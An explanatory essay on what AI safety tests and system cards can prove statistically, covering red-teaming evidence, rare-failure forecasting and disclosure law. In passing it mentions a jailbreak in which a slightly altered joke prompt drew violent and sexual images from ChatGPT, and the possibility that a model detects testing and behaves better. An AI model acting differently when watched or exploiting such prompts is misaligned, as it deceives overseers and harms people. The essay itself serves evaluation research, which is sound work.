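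Outsiders don't need all of this material to be public. Maple and colleagues reserve their prompts, answers and scoring records for authorised auditors and researchers, but publish their judge's error rates. Developers could give auditors similar access to test records and to counts of attempted attacks after release, without publishing working attacks or users' conversations.

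## How much does a clean test result prove?

OpenAI gave no sample size for either of GPT-4V's perfect refusal scores. The size matters because a perfect score on 40 prompts is compatible with a failure rate of 7%, while one on 4,000 would be surprising if the rate were above 0.08%.

### The failure rate that a clean result still allows

Suppose a model fails on a share p of requests, and a tester draws n requests independently. The model passes the first with probability 1 − p and passes all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean result, statisticians usually look for the rate at which such a result would happen only 5% of the time:

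(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking logarithms of the first equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three. Drug-safety specialists use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

Bandana Kaur applies this reasoning to AI safety tests in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. AdvBench, a widely used test set, contains 520 harmful text prompts. A model with no failures on these prompts could still have a failure rate of up to 0.57%, or about one in 174. A model that fails once in 1,000 requests would pass all 520 prompts 59.4% of the time (0.999⁵²⁰).

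The 0.57% is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. Saying that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.57% requires a further assumption about which rates were likely before the test. If all rates were equally likely beforehand, the limit for 520 prompts is almost the same.

The most common error bars for test scores don't work when a test finds no failures. They use the standard error √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the measured failure rate and n is the number of trials. If p̂ is zero, the standard error is also zero, and the result looks certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend other intervals that avoid this problem and are just as easy to compute. Many tests come with no error bars at all. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found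 that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail proportions, typically without confidence intervals.

A clean result also depends on how well the testers looked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thorough the detection methods were whenever a trial reports no side effects. If a judge notices only half of a model's harmful answers, the limit for 520 prompts doubles to about 1.15%. A lenient scoring rule may also produce a score of zero where a stricter one would count many harmful answers. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026), one set of prompts had an unsafe rate of 97% under its own rules and between 12% and 45% under the rules of four other benchmarks.

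### What the limit means for a million requests

If users send a model one million requests like those in its test and it refuses 97.2% of them, as GPT-4V did with requests for illicit advice, it answers the other 28,000.

That number assumes the true rate equals the measured 97.2%. The smallest test that fits OpenAI's figures has 36 prompts and one failure. With so few prompts, the same 5% standard allows a failure rate of up to 12.5%, or 125,000 answered requests in a million.

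A model that refuses all 100 prompts in a test could still have a failure rate of about 3%, which would mean 30,000 answered requests out of a million. If it refuses all the prompts in a test of 1,000, the upper limit is about 0.3%, or 3,000 requests. A perfect score on 100 prompts therefore leaves room for about as many failures as a 97.2% refusal rate implies.

Some of the answers would be harmless, and real requests vary more than this example assumes. Forecasts for much larger volumes need further assumptions.

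### When one failure outweighs a clean result

A developer may want to know whether a new model is safer than the old one, which is harder to establish than an upper limit. Kaur compares two hypotheses: that the model fails at rate p, and that it fails at half that rate. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the test result under the worse hypothesis divided by its probability under the better one. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. For n independent requests, the ratios are:

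- No failures: [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ
- One failure: 2 × [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ⁻¹

The 2 appears because each request is twice as likely to fail under the worse hypothesis. The table applies these formulas to 520 prompts, starting from a 50% chance that the worse hypothesis is true.

| Worse rate (the better rate is half of it) | Chance of the worse rate after no failures | Chance of the worse rate after one failure |
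|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7% | 13% |
| 1 in 200 | 21% | 35% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 44% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 49% | 66% |
| 1 in 100,000 | Just under 50% | 67% |

If the worse rate is 1 in 100, a clean result is strong evidence. A model that bad would fail about five of 520 requests on average, so it would be unlikely to pass them all. If the worse rate is 1 in 10,000, both models would nearly always pass, and the developer learns almost nothing from a clean result. A single failure would then be much stronger evidence than a clean result.

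Kaur calculates that a clean result and a single failure carry equal weight when the worse rate is about 0.13%, or one in 750. Above that rate, the clean result is the stronger evidence, which Kaur offers as a reply to people who dismiss safety benchmarks altogether. The reply is correct but easy to misread. Once the worse rate exceeds about 0.27%, a single failure also favours the safer hypothesis, because the worse model should have failed more often. At a rate of 1 in 100, both results would favour the safer hypothesis, so the clean result isn't outweighing evidence against it.

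One failure can also prove that the model is capable of producing a certain output, if testers can reproduce the output and have ruled out a mistake by the judge. No number of clean results can prove that the model is incapable of producing it.

### How large a test has to be

Rearranging the formula for a clean result gives the number of prompts a developer needs for each strength of claim. Kaur calls the result a claims ladder:

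| Claim after zero failures | Rate of 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The failure rate has a 95% upper limit | Any number | Any number | Any number | Any number |
| The odds of the worse hypothesis fall by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
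| The odds fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

For common harms, a clean test result supports a fairly strong claim if the prompts are well chosen. When a model passes all 520 AdvBench prompts, the odds that its failure rate is 1% rather than 0.5% fall by a factor of nearly 14. Seven of the eight test sets Kaur examined have the 299 prompts needed to catch a model with a 1% failure rate at least 95% of the time. A developer can run a test of that size in an afternoon.

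How strong the evidence needs to be depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Kaur gives the example of a regulator that considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. If the regulator starts with even odds that the model is unsafe, it should approve the release only after those odds have fallen by a factor of 100. That takes 915 clean results at a rate of 1 in 100, but more than 92,000 at 1 in 10,000.

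A developer can have good evidence that a new model rarely fails but poor evidence that it improves on its predecessor, because detecting an improvement takes more prompts than showing that failures are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, a developer needs about 3,700 prompts for each model. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance is 23%.

The ladder assumes that the requests are independent, that they represent the use in question, and that testers apply one scoring rule. It also depends on Kaur's choice to compare each rate with half that rate. If Kaur had instead compared each rate with that of a model that almost never fails, about half as many prompts would have shifted the odds by the same factor. Even then, 520 prompts would be too few to test for a harm that occurs once in 10,000 requests.

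### Harms too rare for a fixed test

Kaur assumes that no developer can run more than 100,000 independent trials for one type of harm. At that limit, a clean result can't even halve the odds of the worse rate if that rate is below about one in 72,000. Nobody has good figures for how rare it is for models to help with biological weapons, for example, so Kaur doesn't claim that it is that rare. If it is, the developer needs another kind of evidence rather than a larger set of prompts.

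A computer can easily generate more answers than the limit of 100,000, but collecting more answers doesn't necessarily mean testing more requests. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) collected more than three million answers from each of five open models by sending the same 313 harmful requests 10,000 times each. Those answers reveal a lot about the 313 requests, but much less about the ones nobody thought to include.

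Repetition again exposed failures that did not appear in single answers. The judge flagged the model Olmo-3-7B on one of the 313 requests when the model answered each once, and on 56 after 10,000 tries.

Angell and colleagues then found a way to measure such rare answers with fewer samples, using a standard statistical method called importance sampling. They altered the model's internal vectors to make it less likely to refuse, and collected answers from this unsafe version. They weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it, compared with the unsafe version. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times more likely to produce a certain answer, that answer counts as one-thousandth of a failure. With 500 answers, the method can estimate an elicitation probability of around 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need 10 to 20 times as many answers.

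This method is a narrow exception to the limits of a fixed test, because it measures only how often a model fails on a request that the tester already has. Angell and colleagues found that even an innocent rewording could change the probability of failure by several orders of magnitude. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so only the developer could use it on a closed model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid building an unsafe version of the model. They repeatedly stop the original model partway through its answers and devote more computation to those that seem to be heading towards harm.

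Rare requests that trigger a behaviour are harder to find than rare answers. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that programs searching for inputs that trigger the rarest behaviours often find none, and so estimate the probability as zero. If a developer reported that estimate, it would reflect the limits of the search rather than the actual probability.

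### Why related prompts count for less

To build a set of 520 prompts, testers usually write some templates and vary them, or ask several questions about each photo. If a model handles one version safely, it will probably handle the others safely too, so each extra version adds less information than an unrelated prompt would.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

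Here m is the average number of prompts in a group, and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Suppose a test has 52 photos with ten questions about each, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the 520 prompts count as about 274 independent ones. The highest failure rate compatible with a clean result then rises from 0.57% to roughly 1.1%. If ρ were 1, the prompts would count as only 52, and the limit would be 5.6%.

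These limits are approximate. Kaur recommends using a statistical model that represents the groups directly, rather than putting the effective sample size into the formula for independent trials. The developer also can't use a clean result to estimate ρ, how strongly outcomes within a group are related, because every prompt had the same outcome. The developer has to take ρ from a test in which some prompts failed, such as one on an older model, or assume a cautious value.

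The correction can be large. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated it for Anthropic's models on tests of ability. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was 3.05 times the uncorrected one. Squaring that gives a design effect of about 9, so the test's 9,622 questions gave only as much precision as roughly 1,000 independent ones. On a set of 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the 2,500 questions were equivalent to about 700. Safety tests that translate the same harmful requests into several languages probably also give less precision than their size suggests, although the loss will be smaller where a model's refusals vary a lot between languages.

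Some researchers count related prompts as a single observation. *Please Reach Out* (2026), which examines how models respond when users disclose mental health problems, rephrases each questionnaire item five times and combines the prompts in many ways. It then averages the results for each of 42 symptoms and treats the averages as a sample of 42. This probably overstates the uncertainty, but understating it would be worse when the claim is that a model is safe.

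Several answers to one prompt also form a group. Kaur discusses a 2023 test of Anthropic's Claude 2 in which the model answered 328 prompts five times each. Four prompts counted as failures, a rate of 1.2% per prompt. If each of the four led to between one and five harmful answers, the rate per answer was between 0.24% and 1.2%. Anthropic didn't publish the exact rate per answer, which matters more to users because they receive answers one at a time.

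### What a failed attack by experts proves

A skilled red teamer may send a hundred messages in a session, each shaped by the response to the last. The messages aren't independent, since a tester who starts with a poor idea may spend the whole session on it. Kaur therefore counts the entire campaign as one trial, so if none of the messages works, the result is zero failures in one trial, not in 100. A second trial requires starting again with a different person, or with a program that carries nothing over from the first attempt.

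Even one red-teaming campaign can provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. Suppose a campaign would succeed 90% of the time against a model with a serious weakness and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. If the campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or one-ninth, and an initial 50% chance that the model has the weakness falls to 10%. By Kaur's calculation, a fixed test would need about 4,400 clean results to provide equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%.

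A high success rate isn't enough, though. If the campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, its failure only reduces the chance from 50% to 40%. How much a failure proves depends on the difference between the two rates, and an attack success rate gives only one of them. Kaur presents both examples, which use invented rates, as illustrations.

To measure the first rate, testers need a positive control, a model they know has the weakness. They run the same campaign against it and record how often they succeed. For an image model, the control could be a version from before its refusal training. Without a control, nobody can tell whether the campaign failed because the model was safe or because the testers weren't good enough. According to Kaur, developers often build suitable models but almost never publish the success rate.

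A control takes many campaigns to use properly. If testers run ten campaigns against it and nine succeed, the true success rate could still be as low as 61%. At that rate, and with the same 10% success rate against an acceptable model, a failed campaign lowers the chance of a serious weakness from 50% to only 30%, rather than to 10%. The control may also be easier to attack than the model under test, especially if the new model detects that it is being tested and behaves better than it otherwise would. The success rate against an acceptable model is even harder to measure, because testers would need a model that they already know to be acceptable.

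### Requests that the test left out

A larger sample reduces the effect of chance, but it can't reveal anything about kinds of requests the test leaves out. Suppose a developer tests 10,000 typed requests in English and sees no failures, which puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.03%. After release, 4% of harmful requests arrive as photos of handwritten notes, and the model answers a quarter of those. Its overall failure rate is then at least 1%, more than 30 times the limit.

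After a clean test, a developer can claim a limit on the model's overall failure rate only by stating an assumption about what the test left out. If the test left out handwritten notes, which make up 4% of harmful requests, and the developer knows nothing about how the model handles them, the limit is about 4%. If the developer doesn't know their share either, the clean result sets no limit on the overall rate.

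Kaur measured how far two well-known sets of harmful text prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, differ from real use. The study compared the prompts with 9,089 messages from a public collection of chatbot conversations, using one method for wording and another for meaning. Prompts within the two benchmarks scored 0.18 and 0.19 for similarity to each other, but only about 0.06 for similarity to the real messages. The benchmarks differed from each other about as much as they differed from real use, so agreement between them wouldn't show that either represents real use.

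These results are less damning than they seem, because the real messages came from ordinary use, and harmful requests should look different from requests for recipes or help with code. The comparison shows that a failure rate on AdvBench isn't the failure rate of an average conversation. Kaur acknowledges that it leaves open how closely the benchmark resembles real attacks. Finding out would take a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur could not find a public one. Kaur thinks building such a collection is more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks. It would need regular updates, since attackers stop using methods that no longer work.

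The closest evidence for images comes from *Are Vision-Language Models Safe in the Wild?* by Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025). Most image tests use generated pictures or text in an image, so the researchers built a test from memes that people had shared online. All 14 open models they tested gave harmful answers more often when a meme accompanied the harmful request. The safest model's rate rose from 1.9% to 8.8%. Memes also drew more harmful answers than the artificial images in earlier tests, which suggests that a good score on those tests can make a model look safer than it is. But GPT-4o wrote the requests, so the study doesn't show how often people would combine a meme with a request like that.

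## What can a system card guarantee?

To judge a clean test result, a reader needs to know how many independent trials the testers ran and how many failed. Developers rarely publish both numbers. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur reviewed nine public documents from leading AI developers and found only one result that gave an exact numerator and denominator for a harm rate. None of the nine documents reported how correlated failures were across related prompts, so readers couldn't correct for that correlation. Kaur calls the review preliminary.

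### What recent cards report about images

The cards in this table date from November 2025 to September 2026. Newer versions followed quickly. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a card for ChatGPT Images 2.6, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 on 9 November.

| Card | Tests with images | Results | What the developer tested |
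|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Images 2.5 | Prompts designed to produce forbidden images | Users would have seen a forbidden image 1.09% of the time with one model and 1.41% with the other | The whole product |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Disallowed requests that combine text and images | Generally safer than GPT-5.6 Sol. Worse on hate, but not by a statistically significant amount | Apparently the model alone |
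| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | No separate section on harmful requests with images | For single harmful requests in general, 94.67% harmless answers when testers reached the model directly and 99.53% on claude.ai | The model with and without claude.ai's instructions |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | None on editing photos | For harmful requests in general, the model complied with 5% or 7%, depending on the version | The chat model, and one input filter separately |

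Google's November 2025 card for Gemini 3 Pro gives the result for image inputs only as a percentage change from the previous model. That doesn't show how often either model failed, so Google's figures don't fit in such a table.

Outsiders seem to have been little involved in the image tests. OpenAI names no outside testers for ChatGPT Images 2.5. For Astra, OpenAI describes internal and external jailbreak testing and worked with the security company Gray Swan on prompt injection. Anthropic ran most of Fable 5.1's tests itself and used outside evaluators to help judge severe risks.

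Ranking the companies by these percentages would be a mistake, for the reasons Chouldechova and colleagues give, because the prompts, definitions of harm and safeguards all differ. Even one company's cards may not be comparable. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and test sets change over time, so readers generally shouldn't compare scores in older cards with Astra's.

### How large was the test of ChatGPT Images 2.5?

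OpenAI published no prompt counts for ChatGPT Images 2.5, but they can be partly inferred from its percentages. Each percentage is a whole number of prompts divided by the size of the set, so only certain sizes fit all the results in a policy area. The table shows the smallest size that fits and the share of prompts for which the user would have seen a forbidden image. Sunburst and Flare are the two models in the new product.

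| Policy area | Smallest set that fits | Images 2.0 | Sunburst | Flare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 193 | 2.07% | 0.52% | 1.04% |
| Hate | 555 | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 467 | 1.93% | 0.64% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 39 | 2.56% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Self-harm | 265 | 1.51% | 1.13% | 1.13% |
| Political | 282 | 1.06% | 0.35% | 0.71% |
| Abuse | 118 | 2.54% | 1.69% | 2.54% |
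| Wrongdoing | 245 | 2.45% | 2.86% | 3.27% |
| Other | 913 | 2.08% | 1.64% | 1.53% |

These sizes add up to about 3,100 prompts, which is a respectable number for a test. The real sets could be larger, because any multiple of these sizes would also fit.

The perfect scores for extremism are the least informative results in the table. If OpenAI used 39 prompts, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 7.4% despite a perfect score, and the older product's 2.56% would represent a single picture.

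The card also doesn't show that Sunburst lets fewer forbidden images through than its predecessor, Images 2.0. The overall rate was 1.09% for Sunburst and 1.64% for Images 2.0, but OpenAI found no statistically significant difference, either overall or in any policy area. Harmless pictures rose from 75.2% to 77.0% of outcomes and blocked prompts fell from 23.1% to 21.9%. Both of these changes were statistically significant, so Sunburst seems to depend slightly less on the moderation layers than Images 2.0 did.

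The card's largest gap is the lack of a separate figure for fake images of real people. OpenAI lists more convincing deepfakes as the product's new safety challenge, yet it puts "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" under "Other", together with religious satire, jailbreak attempts and requests based on images. Sunburst's 1.64% covers all of these. Readers can't tell from this figure how often the product would undress a colleague in an uploaded photo, and the figure for sexual content doesn't separate real people from invented ones.

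The card gives no figures for some claims. OpenAI built a set of images to test the monitor that blocks biological misuse, but reports only that the monitor's precision (the share of its alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of violations it catches) are comparable to those of its text systems.

### What a card can establish

At best, a system card shows that the developer ran certain tests on a certain version of a model, with certain safeguards, and got certain results. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, so Anthropic notes in each section which of the two it tested. A result for Mythos shows what the shared model can do, which may differ greatly from what a Fable user can get it to do.

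Developers sometimes have to correct even the results in a system card. On 22 September, 19 days after publishing Astra's card, OpenAI revised the scores on a set of health questions because it had configured the test wrongly. For the earlier GPT-5.2, OpenAI manually reviewed the apparent failures in an image test on self-harm and found that the automatic grader had marked some acceptable answers as unsafe. It concluded that the model met its launch requirements, and it put off fixing the grader. That conclusion may well have been right, but readers had to rely on OpenAI's judgment.

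Outsiders can check some of this without testing the models. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google, to assess how transparent and verifiable they are. Such a review can show that a denominator is missing but can't recover it. Kaur uses a theorem from information theory to make the related point that relabelling or reformatting a test result can't make it stronger evidence than it was when the testers recorded it.

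### What a card cannot cover

A system card describes a product around the day of its release. Each of the following changes can make the card's figures a poor guide to what happens later, and each has happened to a recent model.

**New attacks.** OpenAI acknowledged in the system card for GPT-5.2 that its jailbreak tests overstate the model's robustness, because it can test only the attacks it knows about. For example, OpenAI's April 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 described filters on prompts, uploaded images and finished pictures. Two months later, the British security company Mindgard got sexualised and graphically violent pictures from ChatGPT by slightly changing a prompt that people had been sharing as a joke, according to B2B News' *ChatGPT safeguards questioned after violent image test* (2026). The attack showed that a harmless-looking prompt can produce a harmful picture. OpenAI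 said it had acted on the findings. A reader of the card couldn't have known how easy such an attack would be to find.

OpenAI added GPT-6 Luna to Astra's card in an appendix on 22 September. By 29 October it had updated Luna and issued another addendum, which its *Deployment safety* page lists. After about five weeks, someone who had read only the September appendix would have been relying on results for an older version.

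**Other products built on the model.** On 29 September, OpenAI added an appendix about dots, a set of always-on agents that run on Astra. An agent that works without constant supervision can do harm in ways that a chatbot can't, so tests of Astra as a chatbot don't show whether dots are safe. But when another company builds a product on a model, the model's developer may not know enough about the product to write such an appendix.

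Anthropic published its system card for Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and revised it two days later. Among other changes, it had replaced a safeguard concerning the development of leading language models with one that hands such requests to a different Claude model. It also removed an outdated footnote about how models behaved under the earlier safeguard. The new safeguard had nothing to do with images, but a developer could alter an image filter just as quickly. Anthropic deserves credit for listing the changes, since a user would probably not have noticed most of them.

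A dated list of changes is nearly as useful as the original system card. An investigator can use it to work out which version and safeguards were running on the day of an incident, if the developer has recorded every change that affects safety.

### What should a card be for?

Some critics think developers rely on red teaming for more than it can do. In *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* (2023), Friedler, Singh and colleagues argue that red teaming can find particular faults in a model but can't assess harm in the social settings where people use the model. They want developers to combine red teaming with impact assessments, outside audits and public consultation.

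The Grok episode partly supports this criticism, because a grader who sees only an edited picture can't tell whether the person in it asked for the edit. But a tester who used Grok on X like any other user would probably have noticed the problem within minutes. The criticism therefore applies more strongly to tests of isolated models than to red teaming in general.

OpenAI treats the system card as one part of a gradual release. Before Astra's launch, OpenAI planned to give its most advanced cybersecurity functions first to a group of testers and later to a wider group of defenders, and to publish the card at launch. It also keeps monitoring for harm and adjusting the safeguards after release, so the card doesn't have to foresee everything. On 9 September, OpenAI added a warning to Astra's card that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across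 settings".

Gradual release is sensible, but it works only if early users resemble later ones and the developer acts quickly on what it learns, which X failed to do with Grok. Unless the developer also publishes what it finds, the public may be left with launch-day figures that the company no longer relies on.

Kaur wants cards to contain claims that others can check. The paper proposes a form for developers to fill in for each type of harm. The form would list the exact number of trials and failures, the number of answers per prompt, an upper limit on the failure rate, the testers' success rate against a model known to have the weakness, and the strongest claim that the test supports. Kaur argues that developers who run a test already have this data. That is plainly true of the number of prompts, but it seems too optimistic for the success rate against an acceptable model, which Kaur elsewhere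 admits is hard to estimate.

Kaur also wants developers to register, before they see any results, the harms they will test, the failure rates they want to be able to detect and their decision rules. Otherwise they can adjust the standard to fit the results. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) raises this problem with Anthropic's biology tests, agreeing that the new model hasn't crossed the higher risk threshold but asking what result would have shown that it had. A developer can go further and predict how often a failure will occur after release, so that later traffic can prove the prediction wrong.

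Another proposal is the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. A safety case has to explain how the test results support a decision, which a system card can leave out even if it lists 20 tests. For an image editor, the argument might start with the model's refusals, then cover the filters, and then how quickly staff remove harmful images that get past both. Anyone who doubts the conclusion can then point to the step that fails.

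Safety cases can also make weak evidence look rigorous. Kaur suggests that a case would be unsound if it expressed more confidence than all its evidence together could support, but is unsure whether the idea would work for real cases, which mix numbers with qualitative arguments. Publishing the counts seems the better place to start, because it takes little effort and nobody can judge a safety case without them.

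### What the law adds

California has made part of the system card compulsory. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer that releases such a model must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card that contains this information satisfies the requirement.

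| Law | What developers have to publish | When they have to report serious incidents | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | A safety framework (large developers) and a report with each new model | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | A safety framework (large developers) | Within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
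| EU, AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models | Under the code, summaries of the safety framework and model report where these help to assess or reduce severe risks | Without undue delay. The code sets limits of two to 15 days, depending on the harm | In force, but the code is voluntary |

In the EU, the fuller model report goes to the European Commission's AI Office, not to the public. The AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing (red teaming). Anthropic uses a single compliance framework for the Californian and European rules.

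These laws would have done little to expose the problem with Grok's image edits. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident, for example through weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Millions of degrading pictures don't meet that definition, so a developer can comply without publishing anything about them. The EU's wider definition of a serious incident includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so it might cover sexual images of real people, but the duty to report applies only to the most capable models.

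A developer can be liable for a false statement in its system card. California's act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

For other harms, consumer law is more useful. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, and the states have similar laws. The commission treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their decisions. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

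In 2024, the Texas attorney general reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies over the error rate it advertised for the AI summaries of patients' records that it sold to hospitals. The company had claimed a rate of severe errors below one in 100,000, which the attorney general alleged was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied any wrongdoing, and the settlement required it to disclose how it calculated such figures. By the rule of three, a test that found no severe errors would need to cover about 300,000 independent summaries to support a limit that low.

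The same reasoning could apply to a system card if customers relied on it. An accurate test report doesn't become false when somebody finds a new attack, so a developer that published the true result for a stated version would have a good defence. A company that used the result to advertise its product as safe in general would face more legal risk. The state lawsuits over Grok, which rest on the same kind of law, are still undecided.

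Consumer law also gives developers a reason to be vague, because a precise failure rate is much easier to disprove than a statement that they take safety seriously. The companies that disclose the most will take on the most legal risk unless the law also requires developers to publish the number of trials and failures.

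## Can failures be forecast from tests before release?

A test that finds no failures only sets an upper limit on the failure rate, so forecasting the rate takes more information than a count of failures. Researchers at Anthropic measured how likely each test request was to cause a failure and extrapolated from the riskiest ones. OpenAI used deployment simulations, which replay recorded conversations between users and older models.

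### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

Most tests record only whether the model failed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead estimated each request's elicitation probability p, the chance that a single answer to it is harmful. If one request produces a harmful answer once in a thousand tries and another does so once in a billion, both would usually pass a test that sends each request once, but their values of p differ by a factor of a million.

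The method has four steps:

1. Estimate p for every request in the test set.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which is higher for riskier requests.
3. Plot the ten highest scores against ln S, where S is the share of requests that score higher still, and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n to estimate the score of the riskiest request among n.

Fewer requests reach the higher scores, so the line slopes downwards and a is negative. The assumption that the line is straight comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, which holds that the largest of many random values tends to follow one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, for which the line is nearly straight at high scores.

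Replacing S with 1/n gives −ln n = aψ + b, and therefore

ψ = −(ln n + b)/a

Jones and colleagues print the last equation with −b instead of +b, which appears to be a misprint. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) give the version above in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*.

The line implies that −ln p shrinks by the same proportion each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has p = 0.0001, and the riskiest in 1,000 has p = 0.001. Then −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91, and the forecast assumes that it will keep falling by a quarter:

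| Number of requests | −ln p for the riskiest one | p for the riskiest one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.6% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 5% (forecast) |

With the misprinted sign, the forecast for 100,000 requests would be 99% instead of 2%.

Even the riskiest of the 100,000 requests draws a harmful answer only 2% of the time, but the others add to the risk. If the riskiest 1,000 all lie exactly on the line and the model answers each once, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 40%. Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk and found that it can be high even when no single request often draws a harmful answer.

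### How accurate were the extrapolations?

Jones and colleagues tested their method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude that rarely refuses generated 100,000 requests about each substance, and the researchers drew small test sets and much larger "deployment" sets from these. When they extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for the riskiest request were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the set sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close.

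Some forecasts were far off. The average error across all sizes was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 on average, a factor of more than 3,000. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the average error was still below two percentage points. But forecasting one in a million when the true probability is one in a thousand matters a great deal if attackers can try repeatedly.

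The forecast was too low 34% of the time. Low forecasts are less safe than high ones, because a developer who relied on them would underestimate the danger. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time and had a larger average error.

Most of the experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because the model can calculate that in a single pass. This understates the risk, since a model can give the same information in many different words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers collected 100 or 500 answers to each request and searched them for a keyword. Forecasts for the riskiest request were off by an average factor of about 1.5, compared with about three when assuming that no later request would be riskier than the riskiest one in the test. This experiment used at most 10,000 requests per substance,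 so its forecasts also extrapolated less far.

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* describes using its method to calculate risks for millions of requests, but the experiments covered fewer. Forecasts for the riskiest request extended to at most 90,000 requests. Forecasts for aggregate risk extended to 500,000, but only by reusing requests from the same set of 100,000. Jones and colleagues expect longer extrapolations to work too, but they have not tested this.

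The method can also help a red teamer with a fixed budget choose between using an expensive model to write a few attacks and a cheap one to write many. When one choice's riskiest request was at least 100 times more likely to succeed than the other's, the forecasts were right about which choice was better 79% of the time. Over all the comparisons, they were right 63% of the time, against 54% for always making the more common choice.

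All of these results assume that requests after release come from the same distribution as the test requests and that attackers do not adapt. Both assumptions are doubtful for misuse, because someone who fails to get a fake nude with one prompt will probably adapt and try a different one, rather than pick at random from the developer's test prompts.

### When the test set leaves out a kind of request

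The extrapolation can miss a rare kind of request even if the distribution of requests never changes. Schwarzer and Niekum describe a prompt that appears once in a hundred million requests and is likely to make the model comply when it should refuse. A test of a million requests would probably not include such a prompt, while ten billion requests after release would include about a hundred. The ten highest test scores would then come from other kinds of request and could not be used to estimate the risk from this one.

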